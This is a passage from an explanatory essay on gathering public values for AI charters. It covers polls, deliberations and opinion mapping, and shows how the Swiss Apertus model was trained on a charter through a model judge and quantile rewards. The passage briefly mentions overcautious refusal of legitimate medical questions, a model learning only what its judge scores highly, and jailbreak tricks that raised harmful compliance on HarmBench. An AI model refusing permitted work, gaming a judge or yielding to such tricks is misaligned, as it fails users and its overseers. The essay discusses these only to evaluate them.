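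Real surveys are usually less precise than the formula suggests. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* describes a 2026 survey of 500 adults in Colorado with a response rate of 8.8%. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, but the published figure is 6.3. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that responded less, which makes the overall result depend more on a few individuals. A simple random sample of about 240 people would have the same 6.3-point margin.

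Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. In 2025 researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, invited 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland to answer questions about AI. Only 734 did, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the technical subject put off some people who knew little about it. Still, 90% of respondents wanted AI systems to always make clear that users are dealing with a machine, and 2% disagreed. The people who didn't respond would have to hold very different views for this to be a minority position.

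Wording also matters, since support for a value can weaken when a question mentions a trade-off. Because many people know little about AI, a national US survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) described benefits and concerns before asking for opinions. In that survey, 31% had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Institutions can also run a poll jointly with someone who holds the opposing view. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a poll on a California AI safety bill by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI oversight, and an economist who opposed the bill. Critics would find their joint poll harder to dismiss than one by either side alone.

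Researchers usually turn answers into a list of principles by keeping every value that passes a threshold. The list can include only values they thought to ask about.

### OpenAI's survey on its charter

OpenAI asked people about specific answers rather than abstract values. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants each saw 5 to 20 requests on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings, but they did not comment on the charter itself.

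To compare these views with its charter, OpenAI gave the document to a model judge and had it rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with the judge about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This doesn't mean that 80% of people endorsed the charter, because a person could agree with most of the judge's rankings and strongly reject the rule behind the others. OpenAI also acknowledges that its judge had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the charter's wording.

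OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed amendments and kept those that brought the judge's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But reading everything by hand would be impractical with a much larger group.

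The changes were modest. The charter already allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, and the new text clarified that this applies to any topic, including a particular politician or party. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, lists two requests that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred targeted political persuasion and restricted erotica.

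OpenAI's staff had the final say. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way, and didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected their views. There are good reasons not to let 1,000 paid or volunteer respondents decide a question such as political targeting after ranking a few answers, but the exercise was therefore only advisory, and OpenAI could ignore the results.

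A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how much can be lost when researchers condense opinions into a list. The researchers used criteria that the same participants had written or rated on a scale from −10 to 10. After cleaning the data, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The researchers then made a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. The list for the Senegal request left out both of these criteria and included a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

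Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. In a later test, scores based on the criteria matched the group's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs of answers. But they predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Deliberations on AI in Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States

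In **deliberation**, selected members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it and then give considered judgments. Nelson favours it because these judgments should be less likely than poll answers to change quickly, and because people can discover shared priorities by talking to one another. In a citizens' assembly, members write their own recommendations. Large assemblies have about 100 members and meet for about 20 days, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). In a deliberative poll, organisers ask the same questions before and after the discussions to measure how opinions change.

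EPFL and the University of Geneva held a smaller assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. Of the 734 people who had answered the EPFL questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 of them in a weighted lottery designed to match the population as closely as possible in age, sex, education and politics. The lottery only partly worked. People who placed themselves on the right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the final group. The lottery also could not correct for an unusual interest in AI, which may be why some people volunteered.

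The organisers asked an open question about which issues Switzerland should deal with and how. Members heard from experts and two national politicians, narrowed eight groups of issues to five, and drafted proposals in small groups. They then voted on which proposals to keep and edited the wording together. Their 20 proposals included a label for work made by humans and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for a federal AI office that would respect human rights and "Swiss values". Among these values they listed humanitarianism, democracy, peace and diplomacy, as well as neutrality, which a questionnaire written in advance might well have left out.

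By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average. The organisers describe the proposals as a basis for further debate, and their February 2026 final report records no government commitment to adopt any.

The organisers' role also calls for some caution. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. The assembly later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, Switzerland's public language model, among its examples. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out.

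In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs led a one-day deliberative poll, with Stanford University and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, on using AI against false information and deepfakes. According to Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people from thousands of volunteers to match the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and Tang explained that participants had to persuade the others in their group before an idea could go further.

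Opinions changed only a little after discussions in Taiwan, according to ministry figures quoted in the Japanese-language notes *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*. Afterwards, 85.3% of participants thought large platforms should bear the main responsibility for protecting the integrity of information, down 3.2 points. Support for heavy fines on platforms that harm that integrity by misusing AI fell by 4.4 points to 85.5%. Support this strong after people have heard other views is better evidence of a shared value than the same figure in an ordinary poll.

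Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then discussed AI policy with companies including Meta, Google and Microsoft, as it reports in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*. Taiwan also passed an anti-fraud law that summer that gave advertising platforms new duties. Lawmakers were already responding to a wave of online scams, so it is hard to tell how much the poll contributed to the law.

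Participants' opinions can change because of events in the news rather than the discussion. To separate the two effects, organisers can put the same questions to a control group that does not deliberate. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 in the control group, the deliberation probably accounts for about 8 points. Stanford used this design in October 2025, when 202 people from the United States as a whole and 52 from Colorado deliberated on Colorado's law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67 people.

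A control group can't show whether the briefing was fair. The Swiss participants became more favourable to AI, and the Taiwanese participants became slightly less keen on holding platforms responsible. In another deliberative poll, which did have a control group, Arnesen and colleagues found that people became more supportive of using AI in official decisions as they learned about specific cases, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Perhaps knowledge removes unfounded fears, or perhaps the people who prepare these events tend to be more comfortable with AI than the public is. Organisers could find out by giving some groups a briefing written by critics and comparing the results.

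Universities also run deliberations for companies. In November 2025, Stanford brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve the final action. They also preferred an agent to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, but it names no product that Meta changed as a result of the forum.

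Deliberation has sometimes led to changes in the law. The Irish government held referendums after citizens' bodies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and relaxing the ban on abortion, and voters approved both changes. An authority that wants people to take part seriously should commit beforehand to answering each recommendation publicly and giving reasons for any it rejects.

Simulating all this with language models doesn't seem to work yet, though it would be much cheaper. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used the survey records of real participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors to create simulated citizens. The simulated citizens did not match the real participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Letting them discuss the issue did not consistently bring them closer to the real group than having each one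 reason alone.

### Online opinion mapping

Online opinion mapping can include far more people than an assembly. Organisers ask a broad question, such as how a chatbot should respond to medical questions, and participants submit short statements. Others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Software such as Polis then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group.

A common alternative to an ordinary vote is to multiply different groups' rates of agreement with each statement. This makes it harder for a large group to outvote a small one, which suits a search for values that nearly everyone shares. For example, if 800 participants fall into one group and 200 into another, statement A might have the support of 90% of the larger group but only 20% of the smaller one, or 76% overall, while statement B has the support of 70% of each. An ordinary vote puts A first.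 Multiplying the rates gives A 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2) and B 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), so B comes first.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) turned the results of public consultation into rules for AI systems. After an online dialogue and a ranking of the results by agreement across groups, a language model drafted clauses from the points of consensus. Experts and the public revised the draft, and the public then voted on it. Unlike OpenAI's participants, the public could judge the final wording. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on a charter written with public input.

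How well the method works depends partly on recruitment. If organisers publish an open link instead of inviting a representative sample, activists can skew the results by sharing it with supporters. Participants also usually vote without hearing evidence, and the statements everyone agrees with may be too vague to guide a designer.

An institution can reduce these problems by combining methods. Legal research can supply a list of candidate values, and a survey can test how many people hold them. Opinion mapping can help find wording that different groups accept, which leaves the difficult trade-offs for an assembly. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is stronger evidence than a high score on any one of them. For example, Swiss survey respondents and American and Indian participants in deliberations all wanted a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and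 the European Union has written a similar duty into its AI Act.

### When majorities go round in circles

Even perfect information about what people want may not produce a single ranking of values. Imagine that a health service is planning an AI system and must decide whether to give priority to privacy, accuracy or access for more patients. The public consists of three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
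|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Privacy | Accuracy | Access |
| Group 2 | Accuracy | Access | Privacy |
| Group 3 | Access | Privacy | Accuracy |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer privacy to accuracy, so privacy wins that vote by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer accuracy to access, and Groups 2 and 3 prefer access to privacy, so those votes are also two to one. Each value loses to another, so none wins overall. Counting points for first, second and third place doesn't help either, since all three values tie.

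The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a great deal of power to whoever organises the vote. If officials first hold a vote between privacy and accuracy, and then one between the winner and access, access wins. If they start with accuracy and access, privacy wins. Whichever value they leave out of the first round wins, even though nobody has changed their mind.

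In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Suppose such a method must rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and must order any two options based only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only way to meet both conditions is to always adopt the same person's ranking.

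The cycle means that no majority has chosen an overall winner among these three values. The groups may still all want privacy, accuracy and access, and disagree only about which should come first. In that case the health service could set a minimum standard for each. It might refuse to share records without consent, require a certain level of accuracy, and extend access as far as those rules allow. People would still have to agree on the standards, but that may be easier than choosing one value to override the others.

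Arrow's theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than rankings, such as asking how strongly people feel. But one person's "8 out of 10" may not mean the same as another's, and people can exaggerate. Majority voting doesn't always produce cycles, either. If everyone sees the options as points on one line, from very cautious to very permissive, and prefers options closer to their own position, the option preferred by the person in the middle beats every other option in a majority vote. Discussion may help people agree on what that line is. When it doesn't, an institution should publish the conflicting rankings and let an accountable body choose, rather than present one voting method's result as the will of the public.

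### Technology assessment bodies

Most of these exercises happen once, but AI systems keep changing, so some researchers and politicians want something permanent. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for the United Kingdom. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

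One older model for this kind of institution is the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, usually to help a legislature decide what to do. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the two parties, sat on the office's board. Staff consulted outside experts and interest groups and wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to electronic surveillance. They normally set out several options instead of recommending one, which left the choice between values to elected members.

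Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 on a promise to cut spending, and they ended the office's funding the following year despite its balanced board. Critics thought its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives still resented its sceptical studies of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some of the same work.

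Germany's parliament has had a similar office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract. A parliamentary committee chooses the subjects, and members from all the parties oversee the work. The office can respond fairly quickly. In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out, it published a study of language models and their possible effects. Opposition parties have a reason to protect the office because they can use it too. Its researchers belong to an institute that would exist without it.

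A body that involves the public can still lose its government funding. The Danish Board of Technology became known around the world for its consensus conferences, in which small groups of citizens questioned experts and wrote recommendations. The Danish government withdrew its core funding in 2011, and the board continued as an independent foundation that has to raise money for its projects. Three cases are too few to prove why some bodies last, but a contract for several years seems safer than a budget that a new majority can remove in one vote. The German office works under five-year contracts, though parliament could still let one expire.

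## How are agreed values trained into a model?

A list of values affects a model only after someone turns it into examples and scores that a training program can use. Apertus, the Swiss public language model, is one example of how this can be done. EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It is a **fully open model**, meaning its builders published the training data, code and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can trace how they trained values into it.

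Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe the process. The team:

1. wrote a charter of 11 articles;
2. surveyed Swiss residents about it;
3. separated controversial requests from the rest;
4. had a model judge score answers to the controversial requests from 1 to 9;
5. trained Apertus to give answers more like the high-scoring ones.

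### The Swiss AI Charter

The team based the charter on what it saw as Switzerland's constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. Version 1.0, dated August 2025, is just over two pages long, and each article has three to nine numbered clauses.

Much of the text could apply to a chatbot in any country, such as the requirements that the model separate verified facts from opinion, refuse to help with violence and make clear that it is an AI. The Swiss influence is strongest in Article 7, on collective decision-making, which favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and gradual change over abrupt change. Under Article 3, the model should avoid taking sides too soon, but distinguish defending fundamental rights from adopting a partisan position.

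A preference for gradual change is a political position, even if most Swiss people hold it. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, and those who had campaigned for decades might have preferred faster change.

Under Article 5, a model facing a conflict between values should acknowledge the conflict, avoid established harms before pursuing speculative benefits, and choose the least invasive option that achieves the essential aim. This is more useful to a designer than a bare list of values, but it still leaves much room for interpretation. Suppose a user wants to stop taking a medicine and cannot get a doctor's appointment for two months. The model should put safety first under Article 4, refer the user to a licensed professional under Article 6, and avoid paternalism under Article 8. Two careful readers of the charter could write quite different answers.

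### What the survey of residents measured

The team drafted the principles before asking the public about them. It then recruited 163 Swiss residents through an ETH laboratory and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 88% passed a basic attention check. Respondents read the full text of each article and said to what extent chatbots should follow it.

| Article | "Always" or "definitely yes" | Neutral or unsure | Agreement, leaving out neutral answers |
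|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 75.2% | 6.5% | 99.4% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3% | 4.9% | 95.4% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 5.9% | 97.5% |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 61.8% | 6.0% | 92.6% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 7.6% | 94.9% |
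| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6% | 5.5% | 96.4% |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5% | 9.7% | 93.6% |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2% | 6.0% | 96.7% |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1% | 8.2% | 95.8% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report an average agreement of 97.3%, excluding people who were neutral or unsure. Including them lowers the average to 90.8%, which is still very high. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The 11 agreement rates average 96.4% rather than 97.3%, and some entries in the full results are 0.5%, although one person in a group of about 143 would make up 0.7%. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall result.

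The survey found that few people in a small, non-random sample objected to the charter. This is a weaker claim than the team's conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values. Respondents could rate only whole articles, so someone who liked most of Article 7 but disliked its preference for gradual change couldn't record that objection. Support might also have been lower if the main question had included trade-offs.

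A second task asked people to rank the 11 principles by importance, which was closer to a real choice. They ranked knowledge and reasoning highest by far, with preventing harm and human agency also near the top. Collective decision-making, the most recognisably Swiss principle, came near the bottom, along with long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts. The survey had no comparison group from another country, so it can't separate Swiss values from what people almost anywhere would want from a chatbot.

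### Sorting the controversial requests

The charter guided scoring only for requests where a good answer depends on a person's values. For technical, factual and mathematical requests, the team used an existing scoring model that its developers had trained on 26 million pairs of answers. The team reasoned that people largely agree on what makes a good answer to such requests.

Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the requests by rating how far ideology would affect the answer to each, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the examples included in its instructions, a question about the capital of France scores 0, one about the causes of inflation scores 1, and one about ways for communities to reduce crime scores 2. A question about whether parents should be able to withdraw their children from certain lessons scores 3.

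The team tested several models and sets of instructions against 800 labels from volunteers at ETH and EPFL. The version it chose matched the volunteers' labels 73% of the time. Any two volunteers agreed with each other 66% of the time, and all of them agreed on only 52% of the requests. There may be no sharp line between controversial requests and others, but a controversial request that is misclassified gets a score that has nothing to do with the charter.

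Some requests were in the controversial group because they were harmful rather than divisive. One published example is a request to flood online forums with misleading health claims about vaccines. After adding requests from two other collections, the team had 72,698 controversial requests and 380,537 others, so the charter guided the scoring for about 16% of them.

### A model as judge

The team needed a range of answers to each controversial request. Five models from Meta and Alibaba wrote some of them, using personas from a library of 200,000, each with its own background and outlook. The team also wrote a persona based on the charter. Apertus, which had already been fine-tuned, wrote ten more answers to each request.

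Those ten alone come to more than 720,000 answers. At one minute each, a person would need about 12,000 hours to judge them, while a model judge can do the work far faster. Anthropic introduced this training method in 2022 as Constitutional AI.

For Apertus, Qwen3-32B was also the judge. It received the whole charter, the request and one answer, with instructions to reply with a number from 1 to 9 and nothing else. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, so the team could use all nine probabilities instead of only the likeliest number. If the judge gives a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is:

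0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

This average can separate two answers that would both have received a 7. The judge then ranked the five highest-scoring answers by comparing them in pairs, because paired comparisons had been slightly more accurate in testing.

That testing provides little evidence of how well the judge applies values. The team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in successive rounds, then checked whether the judge's scores reflected the decline in quality. The instructions suggested adding factual errors, contradictions, typos, irrelevant material or misplaced certainty. A judge that detects such faults can apply Articles 1 and 2, on quality and reasoning. But none of the suggested changes made an answer more partisan, more paternalistic or less respectful of privacy. A better test would compare the judge's scores with those of Swiss residents who had read the charter.

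Another weakness is that the judge returns only a number. Hernández-Cano and colleagues numbered the clauses so that the judge could base its scores on particular passages, but the output doesn't record which clause mattered. An auditor can run the judge again and get the score, but not the reason for it. Yet under Article 5 of the charter, transparent reasoning matters as much as the outcome.

Official descriptions of the process have also been somewhat imprecise. In USI's *Apertus* (2025), a news item from the university in Lugano, the director of a partner institute said that the developers check responses for appropriateness and reinforce them positively or negatively. A reader could easily assume that people do the checking. But in his slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026), Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, says that the charter training uses no direct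 human feedback.

Schlag also argues for public models because whoever trains a model decides its values and refusals, and outsourcing the training leaves those decisions to foreign developers. Yet a Chinese company's model sorted the requests, wrote some of the candidate answers and scored all the answers, including its own, against the Swiss charter.

The team chose Qwen3-32B because it has downloadable weights, so they could run it on their own computers, and because it did best in the sorting test. Nothing published shows that it pushed Apertus towards Chinese government positions. But Pan and Xu found that other Chinese models often refused questions about Chinese politics, so Taiwan and Tibet would be sensible topics to check. The slides refer to "a diversity" of open-weight judges, while the 2025 report names only Qwen3-32B as the judge for the charter. Using judges from several developers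 would help, especially if people then reviewed the answers on which the judges disagreed most.

### From a score to a change in the weights

The team trained Apertus on the scores with a method from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025). It starts from the **quantile reward**, which is the share of reference answers that score no higher than the candidate answer. The reference answers are the ten that Apertus wrote after fine-tuning:

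R_q(x, y) = (number of reference answers to x that score no higher than y) / 10

Here x is the request and y is the candidate answer. Suppose the ten reference answers score 3.1, 4.0, 4.6, 5.2, 5.8, 6.1, 6.5, 7.0, 7.4 and 8.2. A candidate that scores 7.6 does at least as well as nine of them, so its quantile reward is 0.9.

The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target:

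L = average of [ R_q(x, y) − β log Z_q − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

The average covers all the requests and answers in the training set, and log is the natural logarithm. The other symbols are:

- **θ** is the set of weights that training adjusts.
- **π_θ(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x.
- **π_ref(y|x)** is the same probability for the reference model, a copy of Apertus from before this stage.
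- **β** controls how closely the model must stay to the reference model. A smaller β allows larger changes. The team set it to 5 divided by the length of the answer in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.
- **Z_q** is a correction that keeps the probabilities of all possible answers adding up to 1. It equals β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Researchers usually can't calculate this correction exactly, because it depends on every answer the model might give. Quantile rewards make an exact calculation possible because, if the reference model writes many answers, their ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the request. Z_q is therefore the average of e^(r/β) over all ranks r from 0 to 1, which gives the formula above.

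At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical. The ratio of their probabilities is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the last term in the brackets disappears. The value of β averaged about 0.03 in the Apertus training, which corresponds to an answer of about 167 tokens. With that value, β log Z_q is about 0.895. Three candidates would then have these results:

| Candidate's score | Quantile reward | Value in brackets at the start | Starting loss | Average change per token that would bring the loss to zero |
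|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.011 | 2.1% more likely |
| 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 0.1% more likely |
| 5.5 | 0.4 | −0.495 | 0.245 | 9.4% less likely |

Small changes compound over a whole answer, so a 2.1% increase for each of 167 tokens makes the complete answer about 33 times as likely. Training may stop well short of these targets, but they show the direction and strength of the changes the method aims for. With these settings, it makes an answer more likely only if the answer does at least as well as roughly nine-tenths of what Apertus would already have written, and its strongest effect is to make poor answers less likely.

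In the team's comparisons, this method did about as well as direct preference optimisation, an established alternative, on the smaller model and better on the larger one. Direct preference optimisation uses only the information that one answer in a pair is better, while the quantile reward also measures where each answer falls relative to the ten reference answers.

But the reward is still relative to the reference answers. If all ten of them lecture the user, a candidate that lectures slightly less can earn the full reward of 1.0. A good answer can also rank last when all ten follow the charter very well, and training then makes the model less likely to give it. The size of the lead makes no difference, since scores of 8.3 and 9.0 both beat every reference answer in the example. An institution that wants a firm rule, such as never revealing a patient's records, would need to add a minimum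 score or use ordinary software to block answers that break the rule.

### Did the charter change how Apertus behaves?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not measure the charter's effect. They compare Apertus with other developers' models on knowledge, reasoning, safety and other areas, but those models differ from Apertus in their data, size and training. To isolate the effect, the team would have needed a second version of Apertus that was identical except that it skipped the charter scoring.

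Even that would not capture the charter's full effect, because the team used it in other ways too. The fine-tuning data included 226 questions and answers based on the charter, among about four million examples, and the team also recommends a system prompt that summarises it. If a deployed Apertus chatbot sounds careful and neutral, the cause could be the scoring, the examples, the system prompt or none of these.

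Some of the safety results bear on Article 4, which requires the model to refuse harmful requests even if they sound legitimate. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the larger Apertus model complied with about 10% of direct requests. When the requests included tricks for getting around refusals, it complied with about 36%. The team did not try to train the model to resist these tricks, because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and left that job to whoever deploys the model.

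The team also tested Apertus by hand with risky questions. It was fairly good at not confirming false medical claims, but was less reliable in languages with little training text. That could be a problem for a Swiss public service, since Romansh, one of the country's four national languages, has only about 60,000 speakers.

The researchers took a step towards testing the charter itself. They had Qwen3-32B read the section on preventing harm and invent situations in which a chatbot might violate it. In one, a recruitment chatbot discourages a woman from applying for a leadership role. The researchers warn that the cases are machine-generated and incomplete. The cases also cover only one of the 11 articles and include no legitimate requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

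Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. Public AI, which runs the model for international users, wrote in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the new version "strengthens adherence" to the charter, but gave no figures. The Swiss AI Initiative's page for the smaller model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists dozens of benchmarks, including several on safety and bias, but none that tests adherence to the charter. According to that page, a technical report was due in the following weeks.

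The 2025 report also announced plans to open the charter to revision by other institutions, communities and the public. There is no sign that this had happened by version 1.5. The document is now called the Apertus Charter, but neither Public AI nor the release announcement from CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, mentions a consultation. In May 2026 Schlag still described the charter as reflecting "our current view" of how models should behave. In November the three news items on the project's front page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, covered the new model, a developer summit and ways to run Apertus. A small exercise could have gone unreported, but a public consultation could hardly work without publicity.

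Researchers at public institutions wrote the charter, and a small sample approved it. Until it is revised, it therefore has a weaker claim to legitimacy than a document that residents had helped to write or that parliament had debated.

### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023–2024

Anthropic, an AI company, had already run the kind of comparison that is missing for Apertus. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Their project, Collective Constitutional AI, collected the public's views before anyone wrote the charter, whereas the Swiss charter was written first.

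Participants contributed more than 1,000 statements and voted on them using Polis, the opinion-mapping software. The researchers removed irrelevant statements, merged duplicates and kept those with strong support in both opinion groups that the software identified. They then reworded the statements for a model judge, which at that time usually compared two answers. For instance, a statement that AI should be honest would become an instruction to choose the more honest answer.

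Each of these steps involved some judgment. Merging two similar statements can lose a distinction that mattered to the people who wrote them, and requiring support in both groups removed the most divisive questions. The remaining statements overlapped with Anthropic's own charter by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

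Anthropic then used the same method to train one model on the public charter and a comparison model on the company's own charter. The researchers tested both for bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer. One question might describe an older and a younger person at a computer shop and ask which of them struggles with technology. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The model trained on the public charter showed less bias than the comparison model across nine social dimensions: age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation.

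Public input did not make the model less capable. The model with the public charter did as well as the other on language and mathematics, and on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it more often reframed the matter positively where the other refused.

This is better evidence than anything published about the Swiss charter, because the two models were designed to differ only in their principles. It shows that changing a charter can change a model's behaviour, but not which principles caused the change. It also can't show how a model with no charter would have behaved, because the comparison model had one too. The bias questions tested only a small part of what participants had asked for, so a model could do well on them and still fail to follow a principle about accessibility.

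Both models are now several generations old, and the project had only a limited effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the charter for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer charter, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. OpenAI's staff also kept the final say after its 2025 survey. Companies have shown that they can train a model on the public's principles, but they still decide which principles to use.

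### Testing a charter in new situations

A convincing test of Apertus would start with two copies of the model from just after fine-tuning. The judge would score one copy's answers using the charter and the other's using only a plain instruction to rate quality. Everything else, including the system prompt, would stay the same. A third copy could use a charter with one clause reversed, so that the charter favoured bold reform over steady steps. If this copy's answers about pensions or energy policy differed noticeably from the first copy's, the clause would be the likely cause.

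The test requests should differ from the training requests in more than their wording. A model that does well on familiar kinds of question may only have learned what the judge tends to score highly. Testers could leave entire subjects and languages out of the charter training and test the model on those. They could also write long conversations, since Clause 10.3, on unhealthy dependence, hardly applies to a single question. For example, a user might return every evening for a month and gradually stop asking friends for advice.

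New abilities also create new situations. Apertus 1.5 can use outside software tools, so the clause on minimising personal data now applies to what the model looks up as well as what it writes. Clause 11.4 of the original charter forbids claims of abilities beyond text generation and trained knowledge. This no longer fits a model that can process images and audio, and training can't fix that, so someone has to revise the clause.

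Raters should judge each answer against one clause at a time, without knowing which copy of the model wrote it. They should include residents with different political views, not only staff at the institutions that built the model. They will disagree about some answers, as the volunteers did when they sorted requests. If raters can't agree on what following a clause would look like, the clause is probably too vague to train on, and the people who wrote it should revise it. Once testers have shown that a model judge agrees with the human raters, it can rate more answers. This judge should come from a different developer than the one used in training, because Apertus may have picked up the training judge's quirks.

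The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the copy with charter training follows a clause in 82% of 500 new requests, and the other copy follows it in 76% of another 500. The margin of error for the six-point difference is:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.050, or 5 points

The true difference is probably between 1 and 11 points, so the charter training seems to help, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 100 requests for each copy, the margin of error would be about 11 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance. Testing 11 articles separately with 500 requests each would take 5,500 answers from each copy.

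Testers should look for too much caution as well as too little. A model could satisfy Article 4 by refusing every question about medicines, but this would breach the instruction in Article 8 to respect people's independent judgement. Testers should therefore match each set of harmful requests with a set of legitimate ones, such as a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. They should also run both copies without the system prompt, since an organisation that adapts Apertus may replace that prompt.

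All this would be expensive for the larger model but more manageable for the smaller one. The Apertus team has published its training code, data and intermediate versions of the model, so a university outside the project could train the comparison copy without asking permission.

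## Can public institutions build models that people use?

The Apertus team could train its charter into a model because Switzerland already had a powerful public supercomputer. Most universities and public bodies don't have one, and those that do still have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. Building a model also takes data, engineers and money for updates, and the model does little good if nobody uses it.

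### What it took to build Apertus

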